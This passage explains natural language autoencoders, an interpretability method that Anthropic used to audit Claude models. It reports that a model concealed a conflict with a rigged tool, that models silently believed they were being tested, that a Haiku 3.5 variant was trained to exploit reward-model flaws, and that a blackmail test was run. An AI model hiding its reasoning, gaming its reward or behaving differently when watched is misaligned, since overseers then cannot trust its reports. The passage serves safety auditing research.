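Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. As in the pair of networks that Vitenko trained, one copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. The loss is

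$$L = \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. It learns by gradient descent, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then raised the explained variance from 30–40% to 60–80%. Nothing in the loss requires the descriptions to be true.

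Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, because latents for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

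In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where the prompts had been translated but the answers had not.

Like Vitenko, the researchers made a steering direction by editing a description. They changed the rabbit in the description of the couplet to a mouse, and steering along the resulting direction changed Opus 4.6's rhyme as intended about half the time. The descriptions are therefore connected, though imperfectly, to what the model does.

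The audit also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description expressed this belief. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned the belief in its text. Making the prompts more realistic usually lowered the rate, as it should if the measure works. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

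Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had used invented documents to teach it about supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and had trained it to exploit them. Agents with an NLA could identify this cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it already had some knowledge of the documents. That is fine for an audit, which aims to expose the problem, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what a particular vector contains.

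The descriptions also include false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text, and further training didn't make these rarer. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. These checks only cover claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts this way, so the auditors confirmed important findings with other methods.

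NLAs need a lot of compute, which is a particular problem for long reasoning. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor again has to choose which ones to describe. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the descriptions of 50 sampled tokens often left out suspicions that the model had stated openly elsewhere in its answer.
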